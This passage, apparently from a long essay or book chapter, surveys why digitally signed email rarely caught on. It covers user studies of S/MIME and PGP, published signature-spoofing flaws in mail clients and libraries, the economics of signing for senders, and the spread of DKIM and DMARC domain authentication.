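Even the 33% probably overstates how many had noticed Amazon's signatures. The question covered email from anyone, and a fifth of the Americans gave the same answer although Amazon had sent them no signed email. If the Europeans got as much signed email from other senders as the Americans did, the invoices account for only 13 of the 33 percentage points. Another 16% of the Europeans said they had received encrypted email, and Garfinkel wondered whether some of them meant the signed invoices.

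Of the sellers, 81.1% used at least one mail program that could check S/MIME signatures, but 58.5% didn't know whether their program handled encryption, and another 9.2% chose the answer "What's encryption?" A program can check a signature without its user knowing anything about it, so this ignorance did no harm by itself. But *S/MIME Survey Results (Sanitized)*, by Garfinkel, Miller and colleagues, shows that many sellers also read email on the web, including 168 who used Yahoo and 112 who used Hotmail. Neither service checked S/MIME signatures at the time.

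The survey also asked what would be true of an email if it was "digitally-signed". People could again choose several answers.

| Statement | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| The signer has somehow certified the content | 48.1% |
| The message did not change after signing | 23.9% |
| I don't understand "digitally-signed" | 22.6% |
| The sender's name is probably at the bottom | 18.8% |
| Only the intended recipient can read it | 12.4% |
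| It is more likely to be truthful | 11.5% |
| Only you can read it | 7.8% |

Only the second statement is clearly right, and fewer than a quarter of the sellers chose it. The most popular answer could mean that the signer wrote the message or that the signer guarantees it is correct. One seller suspected that it was a trick question with no correct answer.

### Icons, attachments and expired certificates

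Signatures were easy to miss in the email programs these sellers used. Outlook Express, the most popular, displayed a small red ribbon. Apple Mail added a line that began "Signed:" but didn't let the reader see the certificate. AOL, Hotmail and Eudora showed the signature as an attachment. AOL scanned this attachment for viruses but didn't use it to check the message. In Eudora, clicking on it opened a window with the certificate's details, which could easily make readers think the program had verified the signature when it hadn't.

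The details, which included abbreviations such as "CN" (common name) and "O" (organisation), weren't much help either. Some participants in *Johnny 2* opened this kind of window, and many of them concluded that the certificate must be legitimate because it contained so many numbers and letters, although a fraudster's certificate has just as many.

Warnings were no clearer. Suppose Ruth signs an invoice in March, her certificate expires in June, and Omar reopens the invoice in July. Outlook Express would mark the signature as invalid, even if it had accepted the same message in April. An archive of validly signed email would therefore gradually fill up with warnings. If Omar clicked on one, he would read that the certificate "has expired or is not yet valid" and have to work out which. Apple Mail, by contrast, didn't seem to check expiry dates on incoming email.

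Checking that a message was signed before the key expired isn't a safe compromise, because a thief with an expired key can backdate the signature. Outlook Express therefore had a reason to be strict, but it didn't explain that reason to users.

Outlook Express also warned about certificates from CAs it didn't recognise. Garfinkel thought both kinds of warning mostly confused and annoyed people. He wanted programs to be more lenient about the problems that triggered them, and to warn when a correspondent's key or certified name changed. Like trust on first use, this approach wouldn't help Omar much with strangers.

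Readers also had little reason to worry about a signature that failed. Garfinkel sent 6,226 signed messages over nine months and never found malicious tampering, but mailing lists broke many of his signatures, and a Canadian government agency's firewall removed the signature attachments. When a signature was corrupted, the mail program mutt displayed a technical description of the failure, then the line "The following data is signed", and then the message.

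Accidental changes can matter, though. In 2002, people noticed that Yahoo was replacing "eval" with "review" in some emails to block malicious code. This turned "medieval" into "medireview", and some of the changes reached print in magazines whose writers had emailed articles to their editors. A signature check would have detected the changes, but this would have helped only if recipients had taken the result seriously.

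These programs are about twenty years old, and most have changed a great deal or disappeared. Garfinkel attributed the bugs to how few people used the software, since more users would have found them.

### What a signature commits the signer to

Garfinkel and his colleagues nevertheless recommended that banks, retailers and other firms start signing their email to customers immediately. It would cost little, since a VeriSign certificate at $19.95 a year could sign any number of messages, and customers wouldn't have to do anything. Of the sellers surveyed, 58.8% thought receipts from online merchants should be signed. Signing would also make phishing harder, because a fraudster can fake a bank's address but can't sign with its key. A mail program could therefore distinguish the bank's messages from forgeries even if the customer couldn't.

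In *Digitally Signed Do-Not-Reply Email*, Garfinkel applies this to notices from addresses that nobody monitors, such as one from the state of Virginia telling him to renew his car's registration. The recipient can't write back to ask if the notice is genuine and can only find out by following its instructions, which is what a phisher wants.

The survey paper also argued that receiving signed email seemed to increase people's trust, even if they didn't understand the signatures. This is the weakest part of the case, because the European sellers also differed from the Americans in age, education and other ways, and most of them hadn't reported receiving a signature. Greater trust also has a downside, since people who don't understand signatures might take one as evidence that a message is truthful.

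Ian Grigg, who had worked on signed contracts for electronic cash, objected to the recommendation itself. In Financial Cryptography's *Digitally-Signed Mail in e-Commerce* (2005), he complained that nobody had established what a merchant's signature would mean. It might protect customers against forged email, or merely show that the network hadn't garbled the message. It might also give the merchant unlimited liability for whatever the email said. He advised merchants not to sign until somebody settled this.

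In a June 2005 mailing-list post, *Digital signatures have a big problem with meaning*, Grigg wrote that he and his colleagues had put signatures on their contracts. They found that the signatures, which he called "crypto candy", never produced any meaningful business result. They did benefit from having a contract people could read, a guarantee that it wouldn't change, and a firm link between the contract and every transaction.

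A retailer could answer much of this objection by publishing one sentence saying that its signature shows only that an email came from the company. Garfinkel's proposal was mainly about automated email, where that is all most customers need to know.

It is harder to give one meaning to everything a person signs. At Harrow Paper, Ruth's program signs every email she sends, so she might sign a firm offer, a rough draft and a joke on the same morning. If she forwards a suspicious email to Omar and asks "Is this right?", her signature covers the forwarded text as well as her question.

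The word "signature" makes this worse because it suggests a person putting their name to a document. In *The Emperor's New Clothes*, a law article on digital signatures, Winn asked whether the metaphor made sense. Among the Amazon sellers, 27.5% thought signing an email was like having it notarised. Garfinkel points out that an American notary only witnesses the signature and doesn't vouch for the contents, so even the sellers who chose this comparison might have disagreed about what it meant.

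### Forging the result without forging the signature

Now suppose Omar is attentive and knows that he wants the signature as evidence that Ruth wrote the email on his screen. The check takes some bytes, a signature and a key, and returns a yes or a no, but Omar sees formatted text, a sender's name and an icon. He can treat the icon as that evidence only if the program checked the same text he sees, the displayed sender owns the key, and the icon came from the program itself.

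A recipient can be wrong about what was signed, or who signed it, even when the signature is mathematically valid. An email can have several parts, some of them hidden, and the signature may cover only one. The From line can contain both a name and an address, and many programs show only the name.

Müller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2019), in *Johnny, you are fired!*, tested 25 widely used mail programs for such failures by trying to make each one display a forged message exactly as it would a genuine signed one. They succeeded with 14 of the 20 programs that supported PGP and 15 of the 22 that supported S/MIME, or about 70%, without breaking any cryptography. In ten of the PGP programs and seven of the S/MIME programs, no amount of clicking would have revealed the forgery. In the other vulnerable programs, a user could have discovered it by opening the signature's details.

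Their attacks fell into five classes. The table gives one example of each.

| Weak point | What the forger does | What the forger needs |
|---|---|---|
| The S/MIME format | Puts two texts in one message, so that the program checks one and displays the other | One genuine signed email from Ruth |
| The connection between the mail program and GnuPG | Hides a fake "good signature" report in a file name, where the mail program mistakes it for GnuPG's own | A recipient who has switched on detailed logging |
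| Emails with several parts | Displays new text, with an old signed email hidden behind it | One genuine signed email from Ruth |
| The sender's identity | Signs with their own key and puts Ruth's name in the From line | A key that Omar's program already accepts |
| The screen | Draws a copy of the program's signature mark inside the email | Nothing |

Genuine signed emails are easy to get because people don't keep their signatures secret. Müller and colleagues took a signed note that Phil Zimmermann had published in 2001 and hid it inside a new message. Apple Mail with a PGP plugin then displayed "Johnny, You are fired!" as validly signed by Zimmermann.

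S/MIME programs resisted this attack much better. All but one marked an email as signed only if the signature covered the whole message. Müller and colleagues wanted PGP programs to do the same, but admitted that this change would break signatures on some forwarded messages and mailing lists, where partly signed email is common.

Two PGP programs and three S/MIME programs displayed "signed" without checking that the sender matched the key. Seven PGP programs did compare the sender's address with the address on the key, but Müller and colleagues got around this check in four of them. In Outlook with a PGP plugin, they put a trusted address in the name field, followed by a long row of spaces that pushed the real address off the screen. They recommended that programs always show who signed a message, as eleven of the PGP programs already did.

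The researchers judged the forgeries themselves by comparing what appeared on the screen, and did not test them on ordinary users. They also reported their findings to the makers of the programs, so the 70% figure applies to software from around 2018, not current versions. A fake icon fools only people who look at icons, so it would not have fooled the many Amazon sellers to whom a real one made no difference.

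Web browsers have dealt with a similar problem by dropping the reassuring icons on secure pages and warning people when something is wrong. Müller and colleagues thought this was impossible for email while most messages are unsigned, because nearly every email would trigger the warning.

### Flaws reported in 2025 and 2026

Mail programs and the libraries behind them have gone on mixing up signed and unsigned text. In May 2025, the security company Codean Labs reported a serious case in OpenPGP.js, a library that several web-based mail tools use, including Mailvelope. Codean Labs' *CVE-2025-47934* explains how it worked:

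1. The attacker takes a genuine signed message from Ruth and adds an extra block of text at the end.
2. The library reads the first part of the message, which contains Ruth's words.
3. It checks the signature against those words, and the check succeeds.
4. By now it has read the rest of the message. When it looks for the text to return, it finds the attacker's block first.
5. It returns the attacker's text with Ruth's valid signature.

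Codean Labs demonstrated this with a signed file from the website of the Dutch national cyber security centre. OpenPGP.js reported the text "Hello from Codean Labs" as signed by the centre. The developers released a fix within two weeks. According to Debian's *CVE-2025-47934*, the flaw didn't affect detached signatures, which travel separately from the text, because the library returns no text when it checks them. Thunderbird had a milder flaw in the same year that made it show certain signed messages as encrypted, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-26696* (2025).

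In December 2025, Lexi Groves and Liam Wachter presented *To sign or not to sign* (2025) at the annual congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. They had found 14 flaws in GnuPG and similar tools, 11 of which affected GnuPG, according to Brockmeier's *Responses to gpg.fail* (2026). Verbücheln (2025) wrote on a security mailing list that most of the 14 meant the tools didn't reliably show what somebody had signed. On 28 December he counted one fixed, one mitigated, three with patches that were not yet in a release, seven without a patch, and two that the developers didn't intend to fix.

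One of the attacks used cleartext signatures, a PGP format that leaves the message readable as ordinary text with the signature underneath. An earlier post, *Inline-PGP considered harmful*, had already demonstrated a way to change the meaning of such a message without breaking its signature. *OpenPGP Cleartext Signature Framework Susceptible to Format Confusion* (2025) describes the new attack, in which the forger disguises a different kind of signed message as a cleartext one and adds false text. GnuPG checks the genuine text and reports a good signature, but by default it doesn't print the text it checked. Anyone who then opens the file reads the forger's version.

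The developers of the tools put much of the blame on how people used them. Koch replied that the only way to know what somebody signed is to have GnuPG write out the verified text. He added that some mail programs have the same problem with forwarded messages, because they don't correctly mark which part each signature covers. His *Cleartext Signatures Considered Harmful* (2025) recommends detached signatures, but he wouldn't remove the old format because too many systems depend on it. In Sequoia PGP's *Thoughts on To Sign or Not to Sign* (2026), Neal Walfield argued that the attack on Sequoia's own tool required users to give the wrong commands and ignore the output. He also acknowledged a real bug, since the tool had checked a different type of signature from the one the user asked for.

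Their advice is correct, but GnuPG's own developers have had trouble following it. A reply to *[Announce] GnuPG 2.1.0 "modern" released*, from 2014, pointed out that the announcement's command for checking the download was unsafe. The writer attached a specially made signature file that made the command report a good signature from Koch even though the downloaded file contained the words "evil stuff". Omar can hardly be expected to know the safe command when GnuPG's developers got it wrong in their own announcement.

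Gutmann, who had earlier looked for people who checked SSH keys, blamed complexity. He was concerned that two researchers had found so many authentication bugs so quickly in a program that much of the world uses to verify software. He doubted that most people could read the OpenPGP standard and work out exactly which parts of a message a signature covers.

### When software reads the result

Several of these problems go away if software acts on the result of the check without showing it to Omar, as software placed in front of an AI agent would. The software doesn't rely on anyone noticing an icon, and a picture of an icon or an address hidden by a row of spaces doesn't affect it. Somebody still has to decide how to handle expired certificates and unknown CAs, but they can do so once, in advance, rather than while paying an invoice.

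Software can still make errors in reading the message. The OpenPGP.js flaw affected any program that used the text the library returned, even if no one was looking at a screen. Müller and colleagues also searched for software outside email that relied on GnuPG's reports. They found the file-name weakness in a library that 717 other applications used, though each application's vulnerability depended on how it used the library. They also found a related flaw in the script that Bitcoin's developers supplied for checking signed changes to their code. A person reading a crude forgery might notice that two parts of the screen disagreed, but a script that looks only for a "good signature" line will miss the contradiction.

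Software can also attach a good signature to the wrong person. As Müller and colleagues describe it, GnuPG's interface tried every key the user had stored and reported the name on the one that matched. It couldn't check a message against one chosen key, so a program that checked only whether the signature was good would accept any stored key as Ruth's. Comparing the complete fingerprint with the one on record is much safer than comparing names. The mail program Horde compared a shortened key code, although people had already shown how to make a second key with the same short code.

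*Git Hash Chain Malleability* (2026) describes a subtler problem in Git, the system most programmers use to record changes to code. An attacker can re-encode a signature so that it still passes the check but changes the hash of the whole signed item. A list that blocks the item by its hash will then miss the altered copy. A payment program that identified paid invoices by the hash of the whole signed email would have the same weakness. It could accept a re-encoded copy as a new invoice and pay Harrow Paper twice.

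Grigg's question about what a signature means is no easier for software to answer. If the manager at Omar's firm signs "Approved, please pay" in March and somebody sends the same email again in June, the signature is still valid. Müller and colleagues suggested a warning when a new email carries an old signature, which would catch the resent email. The warning wouldn't help if the manager had signed the question "Should we pay invoice 4417 today?" and the software treated it as an order.

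## Why people with working tools still do not sign

Many people who have working tools seldom use them. Difficulty of use therefore can't fully explain why so much email is unsigned, although the laboratory failures fit that explanation. Most of the evidence about these people concerns encryption. It applies only partly to signing, because people encrypt and sign for different reasons.

### People who could already use the tools

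Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *We're on the Same Page*, had 25 pairs of students try three encrypted email tools. The students gave two of them usability scores of about 72 out of 100, roughly twice what Mailvelope had scored. Afterwards, 72% agreed that they wanted to be able to encrypt their email, but only 20% that they would do so frequently. One student thought encryption would be nice to have, but couldn't think of anyone to send information that needed encrypting.

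Motivated people can also learn a difficult tool. *The Motivated Can Encrypt (Even with PGP)* (Borradaile, Kretschmer et al., 2021) surveyed 19 people, mostly American activists, who had learned to encrypt email at PGP workshops. More than 100 people had worked through the workshops' 20-step worksheet, and only one failed to send an encrypted email by the end. Between 6 and 40 months after their workshops, more than half of the 19 were still using PGP, although easier messaging apps had become common.

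Ease of use still mattered, since people who kept using PGP had generally found it fairly easy. They also either wanted to protect their own information or did little or no risky activism. To the researchers' disappointment, people whose activism was riskier were less likely to continue. As in Braun and Oostveen's survey, people who had given up PGP may have been less likely to respond.

The closest evidence on signing comes from an organisation that staged protests and had opponents who wanted to know its plans. *Secrecy, flagging, and paranoia* (Gaw, Felten and Fernandez-Kelly, 2006) found that the organisation's staff considered it paranoid to encrypt everything. *Ideals and Reality* (Gaw, 2009) describes the interviews with nine employees in more detail. Staff used PGP for protest plans and donors' card numbers, and the IT department helped them set it up. One colleague irritated a fundraiser,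 whom Gaw calls Abe, by encrypting even meeting requests, because Abe had to type his passphrase to read them.

Abe and a researcher called Woodward both had key pairs and encrypted email regularly, but neither routinely signed it. Woodward knew of a button that encrypted and signed together, and he signed only messages he was encrypting anyway. Abe did not sign because he considered it one of the "more complicated things", although it takes fewer steps than encrypting. Gaw had expected the staff to care about tampering as much as secrecy, but the interviews never covered forged or altered messages.

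Gaw didn't explore signing in depth, and two people are too few to show how common their habits are. Still, both had keys, technical help and real opponents but didn't routinely sign.

### Who pays and who benefits

People may be right to ignore a security measure that works. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that following security advice costs everyone time, while only a few people would have suffered the attack it prevents. In his account, the advice is worth following only if:

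**cost of following it < reduction in the chance of an attack × harm from an attack**

Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow uses more time than it saves, even if it prevents every attack.

Herley estimated that phishing cost American internet users $60 million a year, or 33 cents each. At the minimum wage, that was worth less than three minutes of each user's time a year. By his figures, only 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year, so the average user's harm was about 1/270 of a victim's, which is the harm that warnings tend to describe.

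These figures are old, and Herley was writing about passwords, web addresses and browser warnings, not signed email. He also inferred people's reasons from the effort the advice required instead of asking them. His argument fits consumers better than firms, because American banks usually reimbursed customers for transfers they hadn't authorised, but a firm that pays a false invoice has authorised the payment itself.

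Signing also puts the work on the sender while giving most of the protection to the recipient. Ruth has to get and maintain a key so that Omar can avoid paying a fraudster. Gaw cites Garfinkel's argument that this arrangement makes signing easier to adopt than encryption, because the recipient doesn't have to set anything up. That is true, but it also leaves the decision to the sender, who has less to gain from signing.

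Ruth does gain something, since Harrow Paper may have trouble collecting its money if Omar has already paid a fraudster. Adapting Herley's inequality, signing is worth her while only if:

**c < s × q × p × H**

- **c** is what signing costs her each year.
- **p** is the yearly chance that a fraudster sends Omar a convincing false invoice in her name.
- **H** is the loss if he pays it.
- **q** is the chance that the missing signature stops him.
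- **s** is the share of the loss that would fall on Harrow Paper.

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Ruth spends $20 a year on a certificate and two hours a year looking after it. Her time is worth $40 an hour, so her yearly cost, c, is $100. The chance of a false invoice in a given year is one in 50 and the loss would be $20,000, so the expected loss is $400 a year. A quarter of that loss would fall on Harrow Paper.

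| | Few people sign | Nearly everyone signs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a missing signature stops Omar | 5% | 80% |
| Expected loss avoided each year | $20 | $320 |
| Harrow Paper's share of that | $5 | $80 |
| Ruth's cost | $100 | $100 |

When few people sign, Omar sees unsigned email all day, so a fraudster's unsigned invoice looks normal to him. In that case, Ruth would spend $100 on signing to save her firm $5. If nearly everyone signed, her signature would prevent $320 of losses, but her firm would save only $80 of that, still less than the $100 she spends.

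Economists call this a network effect, meaning a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. Gaw applies the idea to encryption, comparing it to a telephone, which is useless if nobody else has one. Signing is a little different because Ruth can sign her email even if nobody else does. But she can't make Omar suspicious of unsigned email in general, and much of the value of her signature depends on that suspicion.

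In this example, Ruth would have a reason to sign if software brought her cost below $5, so ease of use still matters. Omar could also give her a reason by refusing to pay unsigned invoices. Harrow Paper would then have to sign to get paid, and a fraudster's unsigned invoice would be rejected. But Omar would have to turn away every supplier who didn't sign, which is hard when almost none of them do.

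### What people say they want

Many people say they want the protection signatures are supposed to offer. Reuter and colleagues surveyed 50 people online in late 2018. Of these, 78% wanted to be sure nobody else could write email in their name, and 80% wanted to be sure nobody could change their messages on the way.

Sixty percent of respondents had never heard of PGP and 64% had never heard of S/MIME, while 24% used PGP and 18% used S/MIME. Usage among the general public is probably lower, because the respondents were mostly under 30 and many were students or worked in IT.

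Reuter and colleagues' survey doesn't really support their conclusion that many users consider signing more important than encrypting. Respondents rated each goal separately, and nearly all considered confidentiality important too. They could also rate a goal as important without doing the work that signing takes.

People can also want to stop others from writing in their name without wanting to sign their own email. Ruth's signature doesn't stop a fraudster from sending email as her, and it helps only if the recipient notices that the fraudster's email lacks it. The 78% therefore couldn't get what they wanted just by signing their own email.

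Among people who had heard of the tools, the most common complaint was that recipients didn't use them, which 70% said of PGP and 61% said of S/MIME. These percentages are very rough, because they match 14 of the 20 people who had heard of PGP and 11 of the 18 who had heard of S/MIME. Fewer people complained about the effort involved. 25% said it was hard to find a recipient's PGP key, and 20% said PGP took a long time to set up.

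Most of these complaints are about encryption. A recipient who doesn't use the tools can usually still read a signed email. But the price of a certificate, which 28% named as an obstacle to using S/MIME, applies to signing too.

Renaud, Volkamer and Renkema-Padmos, in *Why Doesn't Jane Protect Her Privacy?* (2014), tested seven possible reasons why people don't encrypt their email. They interviewed 21 students and staff at the University of Glasgow and gave the same questions to 25 computing students. The answers supported four of the reasons:

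- People knew about threats to their privacy but weren't concerned.
- They were concerned, but about other threats, mainly stolen passwords and infected attachments.
- They knew that others could read their email on the way or at the provider, but saw no need to act.
- They wanted to act but didn't know that encryption would help.

Hardly anyone mentioned being unable to encrypt. However, the researchers deliberately didn't bring up end-to-end encryption or ask whether anyone had tried it, so their silence doesn't show that people would have found the tools easy to use.

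Some participants said they had nothing to hide. This is a reason not to encrypt email, but not a reason to leave it unsigned, because a fraudster could impersonate Ruth even if all her email were public. Thomas Ptacek, a critic of encrypted email, argued that ordinary people don't exchange email that any powerful adversary would bother to read, a claim Sequoia PGP quotes and rejects. Even if he is right, his argument doesn't count against signing, because a thief who wants a false invoice paid has good reason to imitate an ordinary person who sends invoices.

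The Glasgow participants didn't always distinguish secrecy from authenticity. One would "definitely encrypt the email" to make sure it wasn't a fake, although that is the purpose of a signature. Another said that contacts had received emails from the participant's Hotmail account that the participant hadn't sent, and that the solution had been to cancel the account. But participants mentioned privacy far more often than forgery or tampering. Someone who rarely thinks about forgery, or doesn't know that signatures can help against it, has little reason to sign even if it takes one click.

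### Providers, employers and deniability

Large mail providers could have given their users keys and signed their email automatically, but Clark and colleagues explain that they had other priorities. Providers often scan incoming email for spam and malware, which they can't do if only the sender and recipient can read it. This gives them a reason to avoid encryption but not signing, because they can still read signed email.

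Providers have weaker reasons to avoid signing. Some alter messages in transit, for instance by changing tracking links, which can break a signature. They would also need a public system of personal keys, and DKIM already helps them identify spam without one. If Ruth's provider gave her a personal key, it would have to help her when she lost it, while much of the benefit would go to users of other providers.

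The providers' filters may also make users feel that they don't need to do anything themselves. Kolis (2021), in *This happened to end-to-end email encryption*, a reply on a cryptography mailing list, suggested that free spam filters give people the impression that "somebody is doing security for me for nothing". This is one person's opinion, but some of the Glasgow participants also thought security was the provider's responsibility, or assumed that somebody had already dealt with it.

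Employers, too, have more reason to object to encryption than to signing, because they can read, search and archive signed email as easily as unsigned email. Gaw describes a 1996 case in which the food company Pillsbury dismissed an employee over comments he had sent by company email. The court sided with Pillsbury, even though it had assured staff that their email was confidential. An employer might even prefer signed email, because a signature helps to show who approved a payment. But a signature can also be evidence against the firm. A similar worry, about unlimited liability, led Grigg to advise merchants not to sign.

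Ruth may not want to leave such evidence either. Clark and colleagues note that the best messaging apps offer deniability, which email signatures don't. One way to provide it works like this:

1. Ruth's and Omar's apps share a secret key.
2. Ruth's app uses the key to compute a code for each message, and sends the code with it.
3. Omar's app computes the code again and gets the same result. Only the two of them have the key and Omar didn't write the message, so it must be from Ruth.
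4. Omar can't prove this to anyone else, because he could have computed the code himself.

If Ruth signed an email to Omar with PGP or S/MIME, he could show it to a court or to her boss years later as evidence that she wrote it. This is useful for a contract, but Ruth might not want it for a joke or a complaint about a colleague. At the organisation Gaw studied, a signed plan for an illegal protest could have helped convict the person who wrote it.

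However, neither Gaw, Reuter and colleagues, nor Renaud and colleagues report anyone giving this as a reason not to sign. It probably matters a lot to a few people but explains little of the low signing rate. Ruth's ordinary email isn't fully deniable either. If Omar keeps the original message and the domain's public key, the DKIM signature can show that Harrow Paper's server sent it.

### Weighing the explanations

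Each of the main explanations accounts for some of the evidence but has trouble with the rest:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence it doesn't explain well |
|---|---|---|
| Signing is too hard | Novices couldn't sign when PGP 9 hid the command, and the activists who kept using PGP had mostly found it easy | Abe and Woodward had keys and technical help but didn't routinely sign |
| People see little need | The Glasgow participants rarely mentioned forgery, and Gaw's interviews never got to it | Most people in the survey by Reuter and colleagues wanted nobody else to write in their name |
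| Nobody gains enough from deploying it | Providers adopted domain signatures, which help them to filter spam, but not personal ones | Domain signatures are also much easier to run, so providers may have chosen them for that reason |

The lack of a strong incentive for anyone seems the most important of these, partly because it helps explain the other two. Software companies have little reason to improve a feature that few customers use, so signing stays awkward. And if recipients ignore signatures, Ruth is right to see little need to sign. Difficulty alone can't explain why people who already have keys don't sign, although it helps explain why so few people have keys.

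The evidence for this conclusion is indirect. None of these studies kept the software the same, changed who benefited from signing, and measured whether people signed more. The surveys and interviews were also mostly about privacy and encryption, so they may miss reasons people would give if asked directly about signing.

If the conclusion is right, easier software would get more people to sign but wouldn't by itself make their signatures useful. A certificate that renewed automatically could reduce Ruth's effort to almost nothing, and she might then sign everything without thinking. Omar would still have little reason to question an unsigned invoice until most of his other suppliers signed theirs, or until Harrow Paper told him to expect a signature on every invoice.

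## Where digital signing did take hold

Mail servers, software archives, messaging apps and some large employers use digital signatures, or something close to them, every day. These systems use much the same mathematics as PGP and S/MIME, but differ in who holds the private key, who keeps the list of accepted keys, who checks the signatures and what happens to anything unsigned.

### Keys that an employer manages

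S/MIME has done best inside large organisations. In its 2026 DMARC standard, the IETF notes that S/MIME is extensively deployed in government but not on the general internet, and sees no sign of that changing.

Suppose Harrow Paper grew to 5,000 employees and wanted them all to sign their email. Its IT department could run its own certificate authority (CA), give Ruth a key pair and certificate on her first day, and set every mail program in the firm to accept the firm's certificates. Ruth wouldn't have to apply for a certificate herself. Her colleagues wouldn't have to check her key's fingerprint, because the firm already knows who works there. An administrator could revoke her certificate on the day she left.

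The firm would also have to decide where to keep Ruth's private key. Some governments put private keys on smart cards, which have a chip that computes signatures and never releases the key. Staff of the US Department of Defense carry an identity badge that also holds their signing key. Ruth would insert the card and type a PIN, so a thief would need both the card and the PIN. She would also need a way to connect the card to her phone.

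Many firms keep copies of their employees' encryption keys (key escrow). Clark and colleagues explain that this lets an employer scan encrypted email for malware and insider trading, keep the archives that regulators require, and recover messages after an employee loses a key. The firm has little reason to copy Ruth's signing key, because she can replace it if she loses it. A copy would also let an administrator sign as her. The firm can avoid this by giving her separate key pairs for encryption and signing, and copying only the encryption key.

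Another option is hosted S/MIME, in which the firm uploads its employees' private keys to its email provider and the provider applies S/MIME to some messages automatically. Ruth's key then stays in one place, whichever device she writes from. But anyone who steals her email password may be able to send signed email as her.

Clark and colleagues describe the resulting deployments as large but siloed. Most organisations act as their own root CA, and their certificates work poorly or not at all with anyone else's. If all of Omar's suppliers did this, his firm would have to decide whether to accept each of 40 CAs.

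Much of this email never leaves the organisation, so it is hard to compare with the 2.8% signed at the German university. Rejecting unsigned messages from outside doesn't help an employer, because nearly all of its customers and suppliers send them.

### Signing for a whole domain

DKIM avoids these problems by giving the signing key to the mail server. When Ruth emails Omar, the following happens:

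1. Harrow Paper's administrator has already made one key pair for the firm. The private key is on the mail server, and the public key is in DNS, the internet's directory of names, under a label called a selector.
2. Ruth writes an ordinary email and sends it.
3. The server signs the body and some of the headers. It adds a header containing the signature, the firm's domain and the selector.
4. Omar's mail provider uses the domain and selector to find the public key in DNS, as *Your Vulnerability Disclosure Is Important To Us* (2023) describes, and checks the signature.

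A fraudster can pass this check by signing with a key for a domain of their own and putting Ruth's address in the From line. DMARC adds two more steps to prevent that:

5. The provider compares the domain that signed the email with the domain in the From line. Under the usual setting, billing.harrowpaper.example counts as a match for harrowpaper.example.
6. If neither DKIM nor SPF (the list of approved sending machines) produces a match, the provider looks up Harrow Paper's DMARC policy. "None" expresses no preference, "quarantine" marks the email as suspicious, and "reject" means that Harrow Paper regards it as an unauthorised use of its name.

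The provider doesn't have to follow the policy. Many providers treat the result as one input to a more complicated filter, according to the standard itself, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026).

When Harrow Paper replaces its key, the administrator publishes the new one under a new selector, and nobody else has to do anything. Omar's provider looks up the key when it needs it, so it has no old copy to compare with the new one and shows him no warning.

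The IETF considered adding S/MIME to DMARC as a third way to authenticate email. It decided against this partly because S/MIME identifies users instead of domains, and partly because of the work of distributing keys, which it calls a "showstopper" in many cases. Key distribution had not become easier, despite repeated promises that it would.

### How large mail providers changed senders' behaviour

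DKIM keys are hard to count from outside because finding one requires knowing its selector. DMARC records always have the same label, so most adoption figures count those instead. Three companies in the DMARC business published counts in 2026. *The State of DMARC 2026* (Chenard, 2026) covers an August scan of the 100,000 most popular domains. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) covers the top 1.8 million, and DMARCguard scanned a list of 5.5 million in February.

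| Domains counted | Publish a DMARC record | Ask for quarantine or rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Top 100,000 | 58.1% | 37.2% |
| Top 1.8 million | 52.1% | 22.9% |
| 5.5 million | 30.4% | 12.8% |

Popular domains do much better, so any figure depends heavily on which domains are sampled. Even the lowest figure covers about 1.7 million domains, and each domain may send email for one person or for millions.

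Much of the growth is recent, and large mail providers seem to have caused a good deal of it. In 2022, Google began requiring some form of authentication on all email to Gmail addresses. The number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received fell by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. In February 2024, Google set stricter rules for anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These senders need SPF, DKIM and a DMARC record, and the domain in the From line must match a domain that passed SPF or DKIM.

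According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Gmail may slow down or refuse email that fails the checks, or put it in the spam folder. A refused sender gets an error code that identifies the problem, such as a failed DKIM check. Google increased enforcement in November 2025. Microsoft began rejecting non-compliant bulk email to its consumer services in May 2025, according to DMARC Report.

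Senders responded quickly to the new rules. In the first sixty days of 2024, Valimail, which sells email authentication, saw 2.5 million domains add authentication or DMARC records. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* also relays Google's figures, including a 65% fall in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users and 265 billion fewer such messages in 2024. Some of that fall may have come from spammers giving up rather than honest senders fixing their settings. The share of domains that EasyDMARC found with a DMARC record rose from 29.1% in 2023 to 47.7% in 2025.

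However, many senders did only what Google required, and Google accepted a DMARC policy of "none". Berezin, writing for RIPE Labs, found 58,064 domains with an identical minimal record, which contains neither a preference for how to handle failing mail nor a request for failure reports. Another 32,682 had the same record without its final semicolon. He thinks their owners copied it to satisfy a checklist and never looked at it again.

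Having an administrator doesn't guarantee that the settings are right, either. *The Coverage Gap* (2026), a study of cyber security rules in Chile, examined 915 organisations that the country treats as vital operators and found a problem with SPF, DKIM or DMARC at 766 of them, or 84%. This count includes organisations whose DMARC policy was "none", which is a weak setting but not a technical error.

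### What a domain signature leaves out

Domain signing became common partly because it verifies less than personal signing. If an email from ruth@harrowpaper.example passes DMARC, Omar's provider knows that Harrow Paper authorised the use of its domain. The check doesn't cover the part before the @ sign. Harrow Paper's server may stop Ruth's colleague Leo from sending email as "ruth", but Omar can't tell from a DMARC pass whether it does.

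For a gmail.com address, a pass shows only that the email came through Gmail, so the sender could be any of more than a billion people. Omar then depends on Google to keep its customers from sending from one another's addresses.

DMARC also doesn't cover lookalike domains or false display names, so the fraudster with the hyphenated domain can pass the check every time. Herr and Levine stress that a pass doesn't show whether a message is safe or its sender honest.

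The checks don't always work even within these limits. Clark and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 18 ways to attack the combination of SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Every mail provider and mail program in that study was vulnerable to at least one.

If Harrow Paper has a strict policy and Omar's provider follows it, a domain signature still keeps a stranger from impersonating Ruth just by typing her exact address into the From line. Ruth and Omar didn't have to do anything to get this protection, and both may be unaware of it.

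### PGP signatures on Python packages

The Python Package Index (PyPI) is a public archive from which programmers download Python code. For years, it let authors upload a PGP signature with each file. It stopped in May 2023 after an audit, which *Removing PGP from PyPI* (Stufft, 2023) summarised.

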